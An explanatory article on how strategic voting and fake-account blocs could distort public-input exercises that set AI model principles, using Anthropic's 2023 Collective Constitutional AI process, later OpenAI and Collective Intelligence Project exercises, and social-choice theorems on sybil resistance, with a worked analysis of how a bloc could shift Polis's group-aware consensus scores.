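# Strategic voting and fake accounts in public-input exercises on AI behaviour

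## How do AI public-input exercises turn votes into principles?

A public-input exercise on AI behaviour is a survey, online vote or organised discussion in which members of the public help decide how an AI model should act. The companies that build chatbots already write rules for their models. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Employees draft both, so a small staff sets the defaults for a very large number of users. Since 2023, developers and civic groups have been trying out ways to involve people outside the companies in writing these rules.

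Many of these exercises ask participants to vote on statements, which are short proposals such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". An aggregation rule then turns the votes into a score, a ranking or a chosen list. Two exercises could collect identical votes and still publish different principles because their organisers picked different rules. Anyone who wants to manipulate the outcome therefore has to exploit the rule or get around it.

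### The 2023 exercise

The best documented case is an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in decisions about technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it stage by stage.

The survey company PureSpectrum supplied the participants, a sample meant to match US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Candidates first answered two multiple-choice questions about what they had recently discussed with friends and family and what news they had read. Only people who ticked "Generative AI/Chat GPT" both times could take part. The team used this screen because pilots without it had brought in spam and confused, off-topic entries. The final sample was 1,002 people.

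Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people mark each statement "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" and can add statements of their own. The team wrote 21 seed statements. It also changed the software so that nobody could submit a statement before casting 30 votes, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each, so the typical participant voted on a small part of the pool. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which is the number of votes per statement, not per person.

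The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant entries, and requests that training on principles could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements for the final scoring, about a quarter of what people wrote.

The team also removed some participants. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, mentions the removal of "invalid participants and comments". The criteria for statements are on record, but neither Anthropic's account nor the body of the paper defines an invalid participant. The company did publish the data from before and after the cleaning. In the raw data, Polis sorted voters into two opinion groups, clusters of people with similar voting records, of 708 and 386 members. That makes 1,094 people against 1,002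 in the final sample, so the cleaning seems to have removed about 92 accounts, or one in twelve. They may have been people who gave up halfway, bots, or something else, and there is no sign of an attack. Still, 92 accounts would amount to nearly a quarter of the smaller group, so whoever decides which accounts are invalid has some influence over the result.

Next came the scoring. The team used Polis's group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated approval rates of a statement in all opinion groups. With two groups the formula is:

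GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The score runs from 0 to 1. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other approve a statement, it scores 0.27, however large the first group is. The idea is to protect a smaller group from being outvoted, and it did have that effect on some contested statements. A statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights failed for lack of agreement across the groups, and so did one that put individual liberty first. (Both were seed statements. Among the participants' own failures, for want of support anywhere, was "AI should be an ordained minister".)

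Anthropic based the cut-off score on the length of its existing constitution, not on theory. That staff-written constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the team wanted the public one to be about as long and dense because it was not going to modify the training algorithm. It therefore worked down the ranking until it had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut-off was close to the middle of the ranking. A statement that 85 per cent of each group approved would have scored 0.7225 and narrowly missed. Because the number of ideas was fixed in advance, each extra idea that made the list pushed another off it.

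The remaining work was manual editing. Three people separately merged statements that repeated one another, then settled their differences by consensus. The team reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, which Anthropic published beside its own 58 in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

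Anthropic then trained a small model on the public list using its usual method, Constitutional AI, in which a grader model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. It trained a matching model on the staff-written list. The two performed about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard benchmark. The votes therefore affected the behaviour of an experimental model, but when Anthropic published the results, Claude itself still used the constitution that employees had curated.

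### Other rules in use

Group-aware consensus is one of several ways to turn votes into principles. Some of the others came from a grant programme for democratic inputs to AI that OpenAI started in 2023.

Inclusive.AI, a university project, used quadratic voting. Each participant gets a fixed number of credits, and casting v votes on one issue uses v squared credits. With 100 credits, a person can put 10 votes on a single issue or 5 votes on each of four. People can therefore put more votes on the issues they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue uses more credits than the last.

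Other teams ranked proposals by bridging scores, which rise when people who usually disagree support the same statement. A team working with Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues, looked for policy wording that had support across different parts of the population. The start-up Energize AI applied the same idea to chatbot guidelines on its platform, Aligned.

Generative social choice, a method from academic computer science, aims for a proportional set of statements rather than common ground. A language model helps write candidate statements, and the procedure then picks a fixed number of them so that each cohesive group gets about its share. With 100 participants and five statements to pick, a group of 20 like-minded people should get roughly one that represents their views, even if the other 80 dislike it.

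### Exercises since 2025

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked model replies instead of voting on rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible replies to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply its Model Spec, and found agreement about 80 per cent of the time. It then used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. A reasoning model wrote the drafts in one version of the procedure, and a researcher wrote them in another. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. Because no fixed formula turned rankings into changes, an attacker could not calculate how a given set of rankings would alter the Spec, which offers some protection. Outsiders also had no formula with which to check the outcome, although OpenAI did release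 the data.

In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rule for scoring a model's replies against the criteria that the same participants had rated or written for each prompt. Participants rated each criterion from -10 to 10. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable total. The fourth root greatly reduces the effect of the number of raters, so sixteen raters give a criterion only twice the weight that one rater would at the same average rating. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated, so a person who writes one and rates it 10 adds as much to the score as sixteen people whose average rating is 5.

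It is less clear how much this matters. The paper presents the score as a diagnostic tool. It also describes a pruned version with at most four criteria per prompt, made by merging similar items and keeping highly rated ones that do not conflict. When the scores were checked against fresh rankings, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time. That check tested prediction with cooperative participants, not what a determined group could do.

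The 2023 rule, group-aware consensus, was used again in trials described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, published in November 2025. The communities included Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison terms. Members proposed and voted on principles in Polis, and the rule selected the final list. Without being retrained, the model drafted each reply, checked it against the principles and revised it. The communities hardly used the resulting models. The organisers concluded that the approach suits systems that people cannot opt out of, such as a school district's tutoring software. If they are right, collective rules are most useful in settings where people also have more to gain by capturing them.

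Some recent projects collect public opinion without using votes to choose a list of principles. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked nationally representative samples in the United States and India about AI agents, with experts available in live sessions. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people across dozens of countries. A round it published in May 2026 included 1,041 people in 64 countries. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a research framework that builds a constitution from people's stated values and their stated reasons for preferring one answer to another.

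Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has let the public decide its principles. OpenAI kept the final say in its 2025 exercise and warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking parts of its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in, which is not a commitment to follow the results. Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the company describes it as a statement of its own intentions.

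None of the accounts from Huang and colleagues, OpenAI (in 2025) or the Collective Intelligence Project describes a trial in which somebody tried to rig the procedure. This is understandable, because an outsider has little to gain when the results are advisory, and no easy way in when the participants come from a recruited panel, meaning people whom a survey company supplies and pays. Evidence on manipulation therefore has to come largely from other systems with similar rules and higher stakes, such as Community Notes on the social network X, or votes that control money on blockchains.

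### Three places to attack

An attacker can interfere with who is counted, with how they vote, or with what is put to the vote.

Interfering with who is counted usually means using sybil accounts, which are fake accounts run by someone who controls several. The 2023 exercise relied on PureSpectrum and the two screening questions to keep them out. The questions screen out people who are uninformed or inattentive, but they would not stop someone who knew the qualifying answers, and both the questions and those answers are now public.

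People can interfere with the voting without using fake accounts. An organised bloc is a set of accounts, real, fake or a mixture, that vote to a common plan. A strategic vote differs from the voter's true opinion because the false vote brings a better result. Suppose a participant in 2023 liked two statements but cared far more about one of them, and both were near the cut-off. Because the number of places was limited, voting "Disagree" on the other to help the favourite would have been a strategic vote. Blocs often vote strategically, but a campaign group whose members all turn up and vote sincerely is also a bloc, and a participant acting alone can vote strategically.

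The people who write and filter statements decide what is put to the vote. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that their 21 seed statements had made a material difference, given that 275 statements survived moderation. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear among the 75 final principles, nearly word for word or merged with participants' versions. Perhaps participants would have supplied the same ideas anyway, since most of the nine are things like not endorsing torture, and the merged ones had close matches among the participants' own statements. Still, the overlap suggests that a well-worded early statement has a good chance of ending up in the list. Moderators have even more power, because one with an agenda could remove a statement before most people had voted on it, and no aggregation rule can correct for the missing votes.

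### A running example

The rules are easier to compare using a small example in which 100 real participants form two camps, of 60 and 40, that disagree on the contested questions. A bloc of 10 accounts then joins them, bringing the total to 110. The arithmetic is the same whether those accounts belong to ten committed people or to one person with ten logins, but the difference matters a good deal when judging the result. The proportions are similar to those of 2023, when the two opinion groups split about 65 to 35 and the cleaning seems to have removed a share of accounts close to the bloc's 9 per cent.

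Under ordinary majority voting, which serves as a baseline, a statement needs 56 of the 110 votes if everybody votes. The bloc can pass a statement that as few as 46 real participants support (promotion) and defeat one that as many as 55 support (blocking). If real support is below 46 or above 55, the bloc's ten votes don't change the result. Results differ under rules that score each camp separately, because ten accounts that pass as members of the smaller camp make up a fifth of it.

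## What counts as capture, and what can no voting rule prevent?

Under majority voting, the bloc of ten in the running example can pass a statement that only 46 of the other 100 participants support. If the ten are real people, 56 of 110 participants wanted the statement and there is little to object to. If one person runs all ten accounts, the statement passes even though only 47 of 101 participants wanted it. The second case is an example of capture, in which an organised minority gets a result out of proportion to its share of the real participants.

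Capture doesn't require fake accounts. Ten real people can win more than their numbers justify by casting whichever insincere votes the rule rewards. But under this definition, a camp that turns out in large numbers, votes sincerely and gets the result expected for its size has not captured the exercise, and some people will object to that.

### Turnout and mandates

*Gaming Polis*, a short guidance page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the Polis platform, defends one-sided turnout. It argues that a large turnout from one opinion camp is valuable because organisers may know less than they think about what those people believe and how their views compare with everyone else's, and because the people themselves may never have had a chance to respond to other opinions. The page treats botnets and targeted attacks as a different problem, and suggests controls on who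 can take part and checks in the later analysis. It gives few details, to avoid speeding up an arms race.

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, start from the premise that a vote reflects the will of a society only if everyone entitled to vote does so and nobody else does. Absent people can therefore distort a result much as fake ones can. They mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part, or roughly 4,800 voters. A campaign that brought in 2,500 of those voters would have had a majority with less than 4 per cent of the eligible population.

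The disagreement is largely about what the result is for. If organisers want to learn what people think, a large one-sided turnout does little harm, especially on a platform that reports each opinion group separately. If a company publishes a list of principles as the public's choice, it is claiming a mandate, and a lopsided turnout weakens that claim even if everyone behaved honestly. The remedy is better recruitment, which is why the 2023 exercise used a sample matched to the US population. It seems clearer to keep "capture" for what happens among the people who take part.

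### Promotion, blocking and resistance

An attacker may want to get a weakly supported statement adopted (promotion) or keep a widely supported one out (blocking). Election researchers call these constructive and destructive manipulation, and they can differ a lot in difficulty. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the example of the veto rule, under which the option with the fewest last places wins. A coalition that wants option *a* to win may have to divide its last places almost evenly between rivals *b* and *c*, so that *a* finishes ahead of both. If the members' votes carry unequal weights, finding the right split can be computationally very hard. To stop *a* from winning, they can all put it last.

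This puzzle does not arise when a statement's score is simply its approval rate, but raising the score and lowering it can still differ in difficulty. If m people have voted on a statement and a share p approve, then b extra approvals raise the rate by b(1 − p)/(m + b), while b extra disapprovals lower it by bp/(m + b). When the rate is above 50 per cent, disapprovals therefore move it further than the same number of approvals. In the 2023 exercise, the average statement had about 34 votes. If 24 of those were approvals, the rate would be 71 per cent. Ten new accounts could raise it to 77 per cent by approving or lower it to 55 per cent by disapproving.

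One way to measure a voting rule's resistance to capture is to find the smallest number of accounts that can change a result. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) uses the standard term "margin of victory" for the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. A sybil attacker adds votes instead of switching them, which takes more accounts. If 45 of 100 people approve a statement, it gains a majority when six of the others switch to approving it, but an attacker would need to add eleven approving accounts.

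The margin depends on how close the vote was, and theorists have studied how large it is likely to be. Xia found that for many common rules, under a broad class of random voting models, the chance that a coalition of B voters can sway an election of n voters grows in proportion to B/√n, until it levels off. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) found in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that for coalitions of about √n voters, this chance rises smoothly with size. In a random election, much smaller coalitions almost never succeed, and much larger ones almost always do. With 1,000 voters, √n is about 32, or 3 per cent of the total, and with 100,000 it is about 316, or 0.3 per cent. Swaying a larger exercise therefore takes more voters, but a smaller share of the participants.

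These figures are only a rough guide, because the best-known random model makes every ranking of the options equally likely and so produces far more near-ties than real opinion does. An attacker also usually wants a particular statement to win. For a large family of rules that award points by rank, Xia found that an attacker is much less likely to make the last-placed of three options win, and that the chance grows only with the square of B/√n.

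The other measure is influence relative to the bloc's size. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes no score by more than L. A group of F malicious voters can then shift a score by at most F × L. This measure suits exercises in which each person votes on only a small share of the statements. Neither the mean nor the median meets the definition, because a statement scored by only one account takes whatever score that account gives it, however extreme.

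### Strategic votes with one account each

Even if every account belonged to a different person, some incentive to vote falsely would remain. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner from three or more options, without using chance, when voters may rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: the same voter always gets their favourite, some option can never win, or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

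Conitzer and Walsh illustrate this with a three-voter example that also applies to a chatbot. Suppose the options for medical questions are to answer fully (a), answer with a warning (b) or refuse (c). Each person votes for one option, the most votes win, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first voter picks a and the second picks b. The third prefers c, then b, then a. If she votes for c, all three options tie and a wins. If she votes for b instead, b wins, so she gets a better result by hiding her true first choice.

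Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about this, although some people argue that democrats needn't, and the compromise does win in the example. For instance, a popular option can lose because everyone expects it to, and well-informed voters get more out of their votes than others. Of their reasons, the most important for public-input exercises seems to be that nobody learns how much support the abandoned option really had. An exercise meant to find out what people think would record the third voter as a supporter of warnings.

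The theorem has known exceptions. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Neither does picking the median voter's favourite, if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. Preferences about how cautious a model should be might fit this pattern, but organisers can't make them fit. Randomised rules offer only limited help. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a randomised rule which never rewards lying must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on at most one person's vote or allow at most two options to win. Adopting the choice of a randomly picked participant meets this condition, but few organisers would want to defend the result.

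Another possible defence, the difficulty of calculating a useful false vote, offers little protection. Under some rules, including the single transferable vote, in which the weakest option drops out each round, the calculation is too hard in the worst case. But Conitzer and Walsh report experiments in which a program often found such votes quickly, even with hundreds of options.

### When extra identities are free

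The limits are much tighter when people can vote more than once. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) considered rules that take any number of complete rankings, ignore who cast them, and may use chance to choose a winner. He required that a rule treat all options alike (neutrality) and that no voter ever gain by staying away (participation) or by casting additional votes, whether or not they match the first (false-name-proofness).

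A rule meets these conditions if and only if it works as follows. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

A vote between two options, A and B, shows why so little is left to the voters. Suppose each option has at least one supporter, and the rule never rewards anyone for opening a second account or staying at home. One more vote for A cannot raise A's chance of winning, because an existing supporter would then gain by casting it from a second account. It cannot lower A's chance either, because a new supporter would then do better to stay at home. The number of votes for A therefore makes no difference as long as there is at least one, and the same goes for B. A vote of 100 to 1 must have the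 same outcome as a vote of 1 to 1, which is an even chance because the rule treats the options alike. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, use the same 100-to-1 vote to show how unresponsive the rule is.

With more options, even unanimity doesn't guarantee a sensible result. If everyone agrees on the best of five statements, it can win only when the rule draws it as one of the pair, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Picking a statement purely at random would give it a 20 per cent chance.

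Conitzer's condition covers people who cast several different votes. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) weakened it to cover only people who repeat the same vote, for example by refreshing a web page and clicking again. They found that no rule without a random element can meet even this weaker condition along with participation and neutrality when voters may rank the options in any order.

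### Making identities costly

Conitzer assumed for his result that extra accounts cost nothing. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, each person's first vote is free and every further vote costs c. Each person gets a benefit of 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. Their best rule for two options starts each side at an even chance and raises the leading side's chance by c for each vote of its lead, up to certainty. If all the votes are for one side, that side wins. An extra vote never raises a side's chance of winning by more than c, so it is never worth buying.

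With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives the larger side a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of four makes its win certain. With the 60–40 split in the running example, the larger side is certain to win as long as an extra account costs at least 1/40 of what winning is worth. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

This gets around the theorem, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a campaign values getting a rule into a widely used chatbot at $50,000 and can get accounts for $5 each. Then c is 0.0001, and the larger side would need a lead of 5,000 votes to be sure of winning, which is more than the whole sample in a typical exercise. Requiring proof that each account is a person would help by making extra accounts more expensive.

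Voters can also gain by buying extra votes as a group. Suppose c = 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If A's two supporters each buy one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that also withstands such cost-sharing, but it gives up most of the improvement. With c still at 0.15, a 60–40 split gives the larger side only about a 56 per cent chance of winning. The advantage has to be this small because members of a large coalition can share the cost of a decisive extra vote, so that each pays very little.

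Standard theory implicitly treats the cost of a second identity as infinite, while most work on false-name-proofness sets it at zero. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) treat both as special cases of a cost that can vary. They note that if attackers buy identities from a third party, the price will depend on supply and demand. An organiser who relies on the cost of accounts to deter attackers therefore depends on a market price that may change.

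### Favouring the status quo

Another way to avoid the problem is to stop treating the options alike. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo should always be one of the options, because organisers who offer only a list of changes have in effect vetoed changing nothing. They also argue that people voting on a new constitution should be able to choose to have none. In an exercise on AI behaviour, the status quo might be the developer's existing rule or, for a new statement, leaving it off the list.

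Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon used this idea in 2019 to deal with fake accounts, or sybils, and Meir and colleagues later extended their results. They ask for two guarantees. Safety means sybils cannot overturn the status quo against honest voters' wishes. Liveness means honest voters can still change it if enough of them want to, whatever the sybils do. The rule requires a supermajority whose size depends on σ, the share of all votes cast by sybils.

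For safety, consider the worst case, in which every sybil votes for a change. Any change that passes must still have the support of more than half the honest voters, who make up 1 − σ of the total. The threshold therefore has to be at least σ + (1 − σ)/2, which equals 1/2 + σ/2. For liveness the worst case is that every sybil votes against. The honest voters can then muster at most 1 − σ, and this has to exceed the threshold:

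1 − σ > 1/2 + σ/2, so σ < 1/3.

The table works this out for 100 real participants who all vote.

| Fake accounts | Share of all votes | Support must exceed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 51 of 100 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% | 61 of 110 |
| 25 | 20% | 60% | 76 of 125 |
| 40 | 28.6% | 64.3% | 91 of 140 |
| 49 | 32.9% | 66.4% | 100 of 149 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 101 of 150 |

In the last row, 100 real people who all agree still cannot pass a change if the fake accounts oppose it. No rule based on the vote count can prevent this and also guarantee safety. Suppose the count is 100 in favour and 50 against, and 50 of the 150 votes are fake. If the fakes are the 50 against, liveness requires the change to pass, because every real person wants it. If the fakes are 50 of the 100 in favour, the real participants are split 50–50, and safety requires the status quo to stand. The organisers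 see the same count in both cases, so they cannot tell which outcome is required.

None of this contradicts Conitzer's theorem, because the rule favours one option and isn't designed to remove the incentive to create fake accounts. It limits the damage fake accounts can do if the organisers estimate their number well. If the organisers plan for 10 fakes and there are 25, the 54.5 per cent threshold is 69 votes out of 125, and a change can pass with only 44 real supporters.

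The higher threshold needed for safety also makes blocking easier. It lets the bloc of ten defeat a statement that 60 of the 100 other participants support, compared with 55 under simple majority voting. That may be acceptable if the status quo is harmless, but if the status quo is a rule written by the company's own staff, the company gains from every blocked change.

Meir and colleagues added non-voters to the model, which makes the earlier worry about turnout precise. Let σ now be the share of sybils in the whole voting population, including those who don't vote, and μ the share of that population who are honest but don't vote. If non-voters could hold any views, both guarantees are possible only when 3σ + 2μ < 1. Even with no fake accounts, more than half the population has to vote, and the Cambridge turnout falls far short. If people stay away at random, the condition relaxes to 3σ +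 μ < 1, which means sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. This is a good argument for random samples, although organisers still have to get the people they select to take part.

### Rules that score statements

Most of these theorems concern a single winner, whereas public-input exercises usually produce a list. Accepting or rejecting each statement separately, against a fixed threshold, removes much of the problem of strategic voting. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, study voters for whom adding a good statement improves a list and adding a bad one makes it worse, whatever else is on it. Such voters have no reason to lie if each statement needs a set number of approvals.

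Fake accounts also undermine rules that require several approvals but not everyone's, because a duplicate vote can sometimes tip a statement over the threshold. Fioravanti and Massó proved that if a rule must also give no reward for repeated votes and keep every possible list attainable, then for each item either a single approval must be enough to include it or a single refusal must be enough to exclude it. These rules remove the reason to create fake accounts by giving every participant the power an attacker would want from fake accounts. In the running example, one person could add any statement to the list in the first case and remove any statement in the second.

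Real principles also interact, so the assumption about voters may not hold. Someone might welcome "Keep answers short" or "Explain every step", but not both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti found that when preferences over lists can take any form, no rule that uses only each voter's favourite list can resist duplicate votes while also satisfying participation, treating items alike and allowing any list to win. Adding a single interacting preference to the full set of non-interacting ones is enough to make these properties incompatible.

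Real exercises depart from item-by-item voting in other ways. Statements competed for the limited places on the 2023 list, and in Polis a vote on one statement can affect another's score by changing the opinion groups. Proportional slates create a separate conflict between fair shares and truthful voting. The theorems give good reason to expect opportunities for manipulation under such rules, but they don't establish how large those opportunities are, and small ones would probably be tolerable.

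Allouah and colleagues limit how far any one account can move a result by using a modified median. It picks the score z that minimises z²/(2L) plus the sum of the distances between z and each voter's score. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can pull against it with at most a fixed force. If L is 0.1, one account that enters a score of 1,000 moves an otherwise unscored statement only to 0.1, and ten such accounts move it to 1. The same limit applies to ten honest people who feel just as strongly, so zero acts as the status quo. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with this kind of protection can always recover a majority's view, even when its members vote on plenty of statements.

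## How can a bloc change Polis's opinion groups and consensus scores?

The modified median of Allouah and colleagues limits how far one account can move a score. Polis has no such limit, because each vote both counts towards a statement's approval rate and helps determine the voter's opinion group. A bloc that votes against a popular statement from within an existing group moderately lowers the statement's consensus score. If the software treats the same accounts as a separate group, they can lower the score so far that the statement no longer counts as a consensus.

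### From votes to groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* the calculation their platform runs while people vote. It starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement, with "Agree" entered as +1, "Disagree" as −1 and "Pass" as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that statement received. If 24 people agreed with a statement and 10 disagreed, everyone who didn't vote on it gets a value of 14/34, or about 0.41.

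Polis leaves out people who have cast fewer than seven votes, because their rows in the vote table would consist almost entirely of averages and they would clump together in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call the seven-vote threshold somewhat arbitrary. Close to 2,000 people took part in a 2015 Polis consultation on whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan, and 1,238 remained after this filter and the moderation of statements.

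Polis then turns the table into a map. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which participants differ most, and keeps the first two. In the Uber conversation, the first direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the votes. The second related to attitudes to regulation and accounted for 6.2 per cent. The map therefore left out more than 70 per cent of the variation.

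Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who have voted on few statements towards the centre of the map. To offset this, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that the person voted on. This corrects only part of the pull. If someone has voted on a quarter of the statements, the missing votes typically cut their distance to about a quarter and the correction then doubles it, so they end up roughly half as far out as they would if they had voted on every statement.

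Polis then sorts the points on the map into groups by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the results barely change. To save computing time, Polis first makes 100 small clusters and then combines them into two, three, four or five opinion groups. It picks the number of groups using the silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to the members of their own group and far from the nearest other group. Polis switches to a new number only after that number has scored best four times in a row. It repeats the whole process as votes come in, starting each time from its previous result.

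Once the groups exist, Polis can score the statements. The full formula for group-aware consensus is:

GAC(s) = product over all groups g of (agrees in g + 1) / (votes in g + 2)

Passes count as votes here, so a pass lowers a score as much as a disagreement does. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the added 1 and 2 smooth the estimates when there are few votes. A group with no votes on the statement gets an estimated approval rate of one half.

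### Ten accounts and two statements

In the running example, suppose that everyone votes on every statement. Statement A has 80 per cent support in both camps (48 of 60 people and 32 of 40), and statement B has 50 per cent in both (30 and 20). Without the bloc, A scores 49/62 × 33/42, or 0.62, and B scores 0.25. If the bloc's ten accounts then join and vote against A and for B, their effect on these scores depends on how Polis groups them.

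| Where the ten accounts end up | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Inside the larger camp | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Inside the smaller camp | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| In a group of their own | 0.05 | 0.23 |

If Polis places the bloc inside either camp, the gap between the two statements narrows but A stays well ahead. If Polis treats the bloc as a separate group, that group's estimated approval rate for A is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one twelfth, and Polis multiplies A's whole score by this rate. B then ranks above A, although none of the 100 real participants has changed their mind.

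B's score falls slightly in the last row, even though all ten accounts support it. An extra group always adds a factor below 1, so forming a group can block statements. It can raise B's rank only by lowering other statements' scores more. That is enough when a list has a limited number of places, as in the 2023 exercise, but it would not get B past a cut-off score that the organisers had set in advance.

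The size of the separate group makes little difference. A group of b accounts that all reject a statement multiplies its score by 1/(b + 2). Two accounts would put B ahead of A, by 0.19 to 0.16, if Polis recognised the two as a group. The bloc can lower A's score without voting on A, because a group with no votes on a statement halves that statement's score.

The Computational Democracy Project intends for a single small group, united in opposition, to be able to stop a statement from scoring highly even when every other group supports it unanimously. This protects real minorities, but it also gives one person with ten accounts the same protection as ten members of a real minority.

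The example understates the power of a bloc inside a camp, because it assumes that every participant votes on every statement. In the 2023 exercise, the average statement had about 34 votes. With groups in the proportions of the raw data, around 22 of those would come from the larger group and 12 from the smaller. A statement that 20 of the 22 and 11 of the 12 approve scores 0.75. One additional disagree vote in the smaller group lowers the score to 0.70, below that year's cut-off of 0.723, and ten lower it to 0.44. Ten accounts among a thousand participants could therefore greatly reduce a typical statement's score without forming their own group, because most participants wouldn't have voted on it.

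### When a bloc becomes a group

Nobody seems to have published a test of how easily a bloc can get Polis to classify it as an opinion group, though Polis's method gives some indication.

To stand apart on the map, a bloc has to vote differently from everyone else on many statements, for instance by rejecting most of what both camps accept. The map shows only the two largest directions of disagreement, so ten accounts that vote like the smaller camp on everything except A and B will land inside that camp. The second direction was weak in the Uber conversation, which suggests that a consistent bloc may be able to stand apart, since it would have little other disagreement to compete with in that direction.

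Complete voting records also help the bloc. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Where participants could keep adding statements, the median participant voted on 15 per cent of the statements available in a first session. Under the √(C/Cp) correction, such a person is placed at roughly 40 per cent of the distance from the centre that they would reach with a full record. Accounts that vote identically on every statement would share a single point further out.

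The bloc's size relative to the other participants also matters. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their nearest centres. A third centre could go to the bloc or split the larger camp in half. A rough calculation treats each camp as a round, bell-shaped cloud on the map. In the running example, giving the third centre to the bloc reduces the total more only if the bloc lies more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the middle of the smaller camp. With ten accounts among 1,000 people, divided in the same way, the bloc would have to lie more than six standard deviations away. An attacker there would need about 100 accounts to bring the threshold back to 2.2.

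Even then, a division into three groups would have to score higher than a division into two on the silhouette coefficient. Ten accounts on a single point are as compact as a group can be, which helps the three-group score, but they contribute only a small part of the average. Ten identical voters would probably fall into one of the 100 small clusters, and Small and colleagues do not say whether that cluster then counts ten times or once. An attacker could find out from the public source code.

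The bloc's task is much easier when the real participants largely agree. Polis considers only two to five groups, so it has to divide people even then, and it is likely to separate a bloc that votes differently from everyone else. If all 100 real participants form one group with 80 per cent support for A, and the ten accounts become the second group, A scores 81/102 × 1/12, or 0.07. This could easily happen in an exercise on AI behaviour, where many statements are hard to object to and the median statement in 2023 scored 0.70.

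Voting early might also give a bloc more influence. Ten accounts that vote in the first hour could be a quarter of the participants at that point, and later calculations start from the groups found earlier. A new number of groups must come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, but this rule was meant to stop the display from changing too often and would not keep out a persistent bloc.

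### How stable the groups are without an attack

Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure, three groups in 20, and four or five in the remaining nine. A separate third group was therefore unusual in Polis's reported results. Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, using the same range of options and leaving out only Polis's step of starting from earlier results. The recalculation matched Polis's number in 70 of 112 conversations, gave more groups in 33, and gave fewer in nine.

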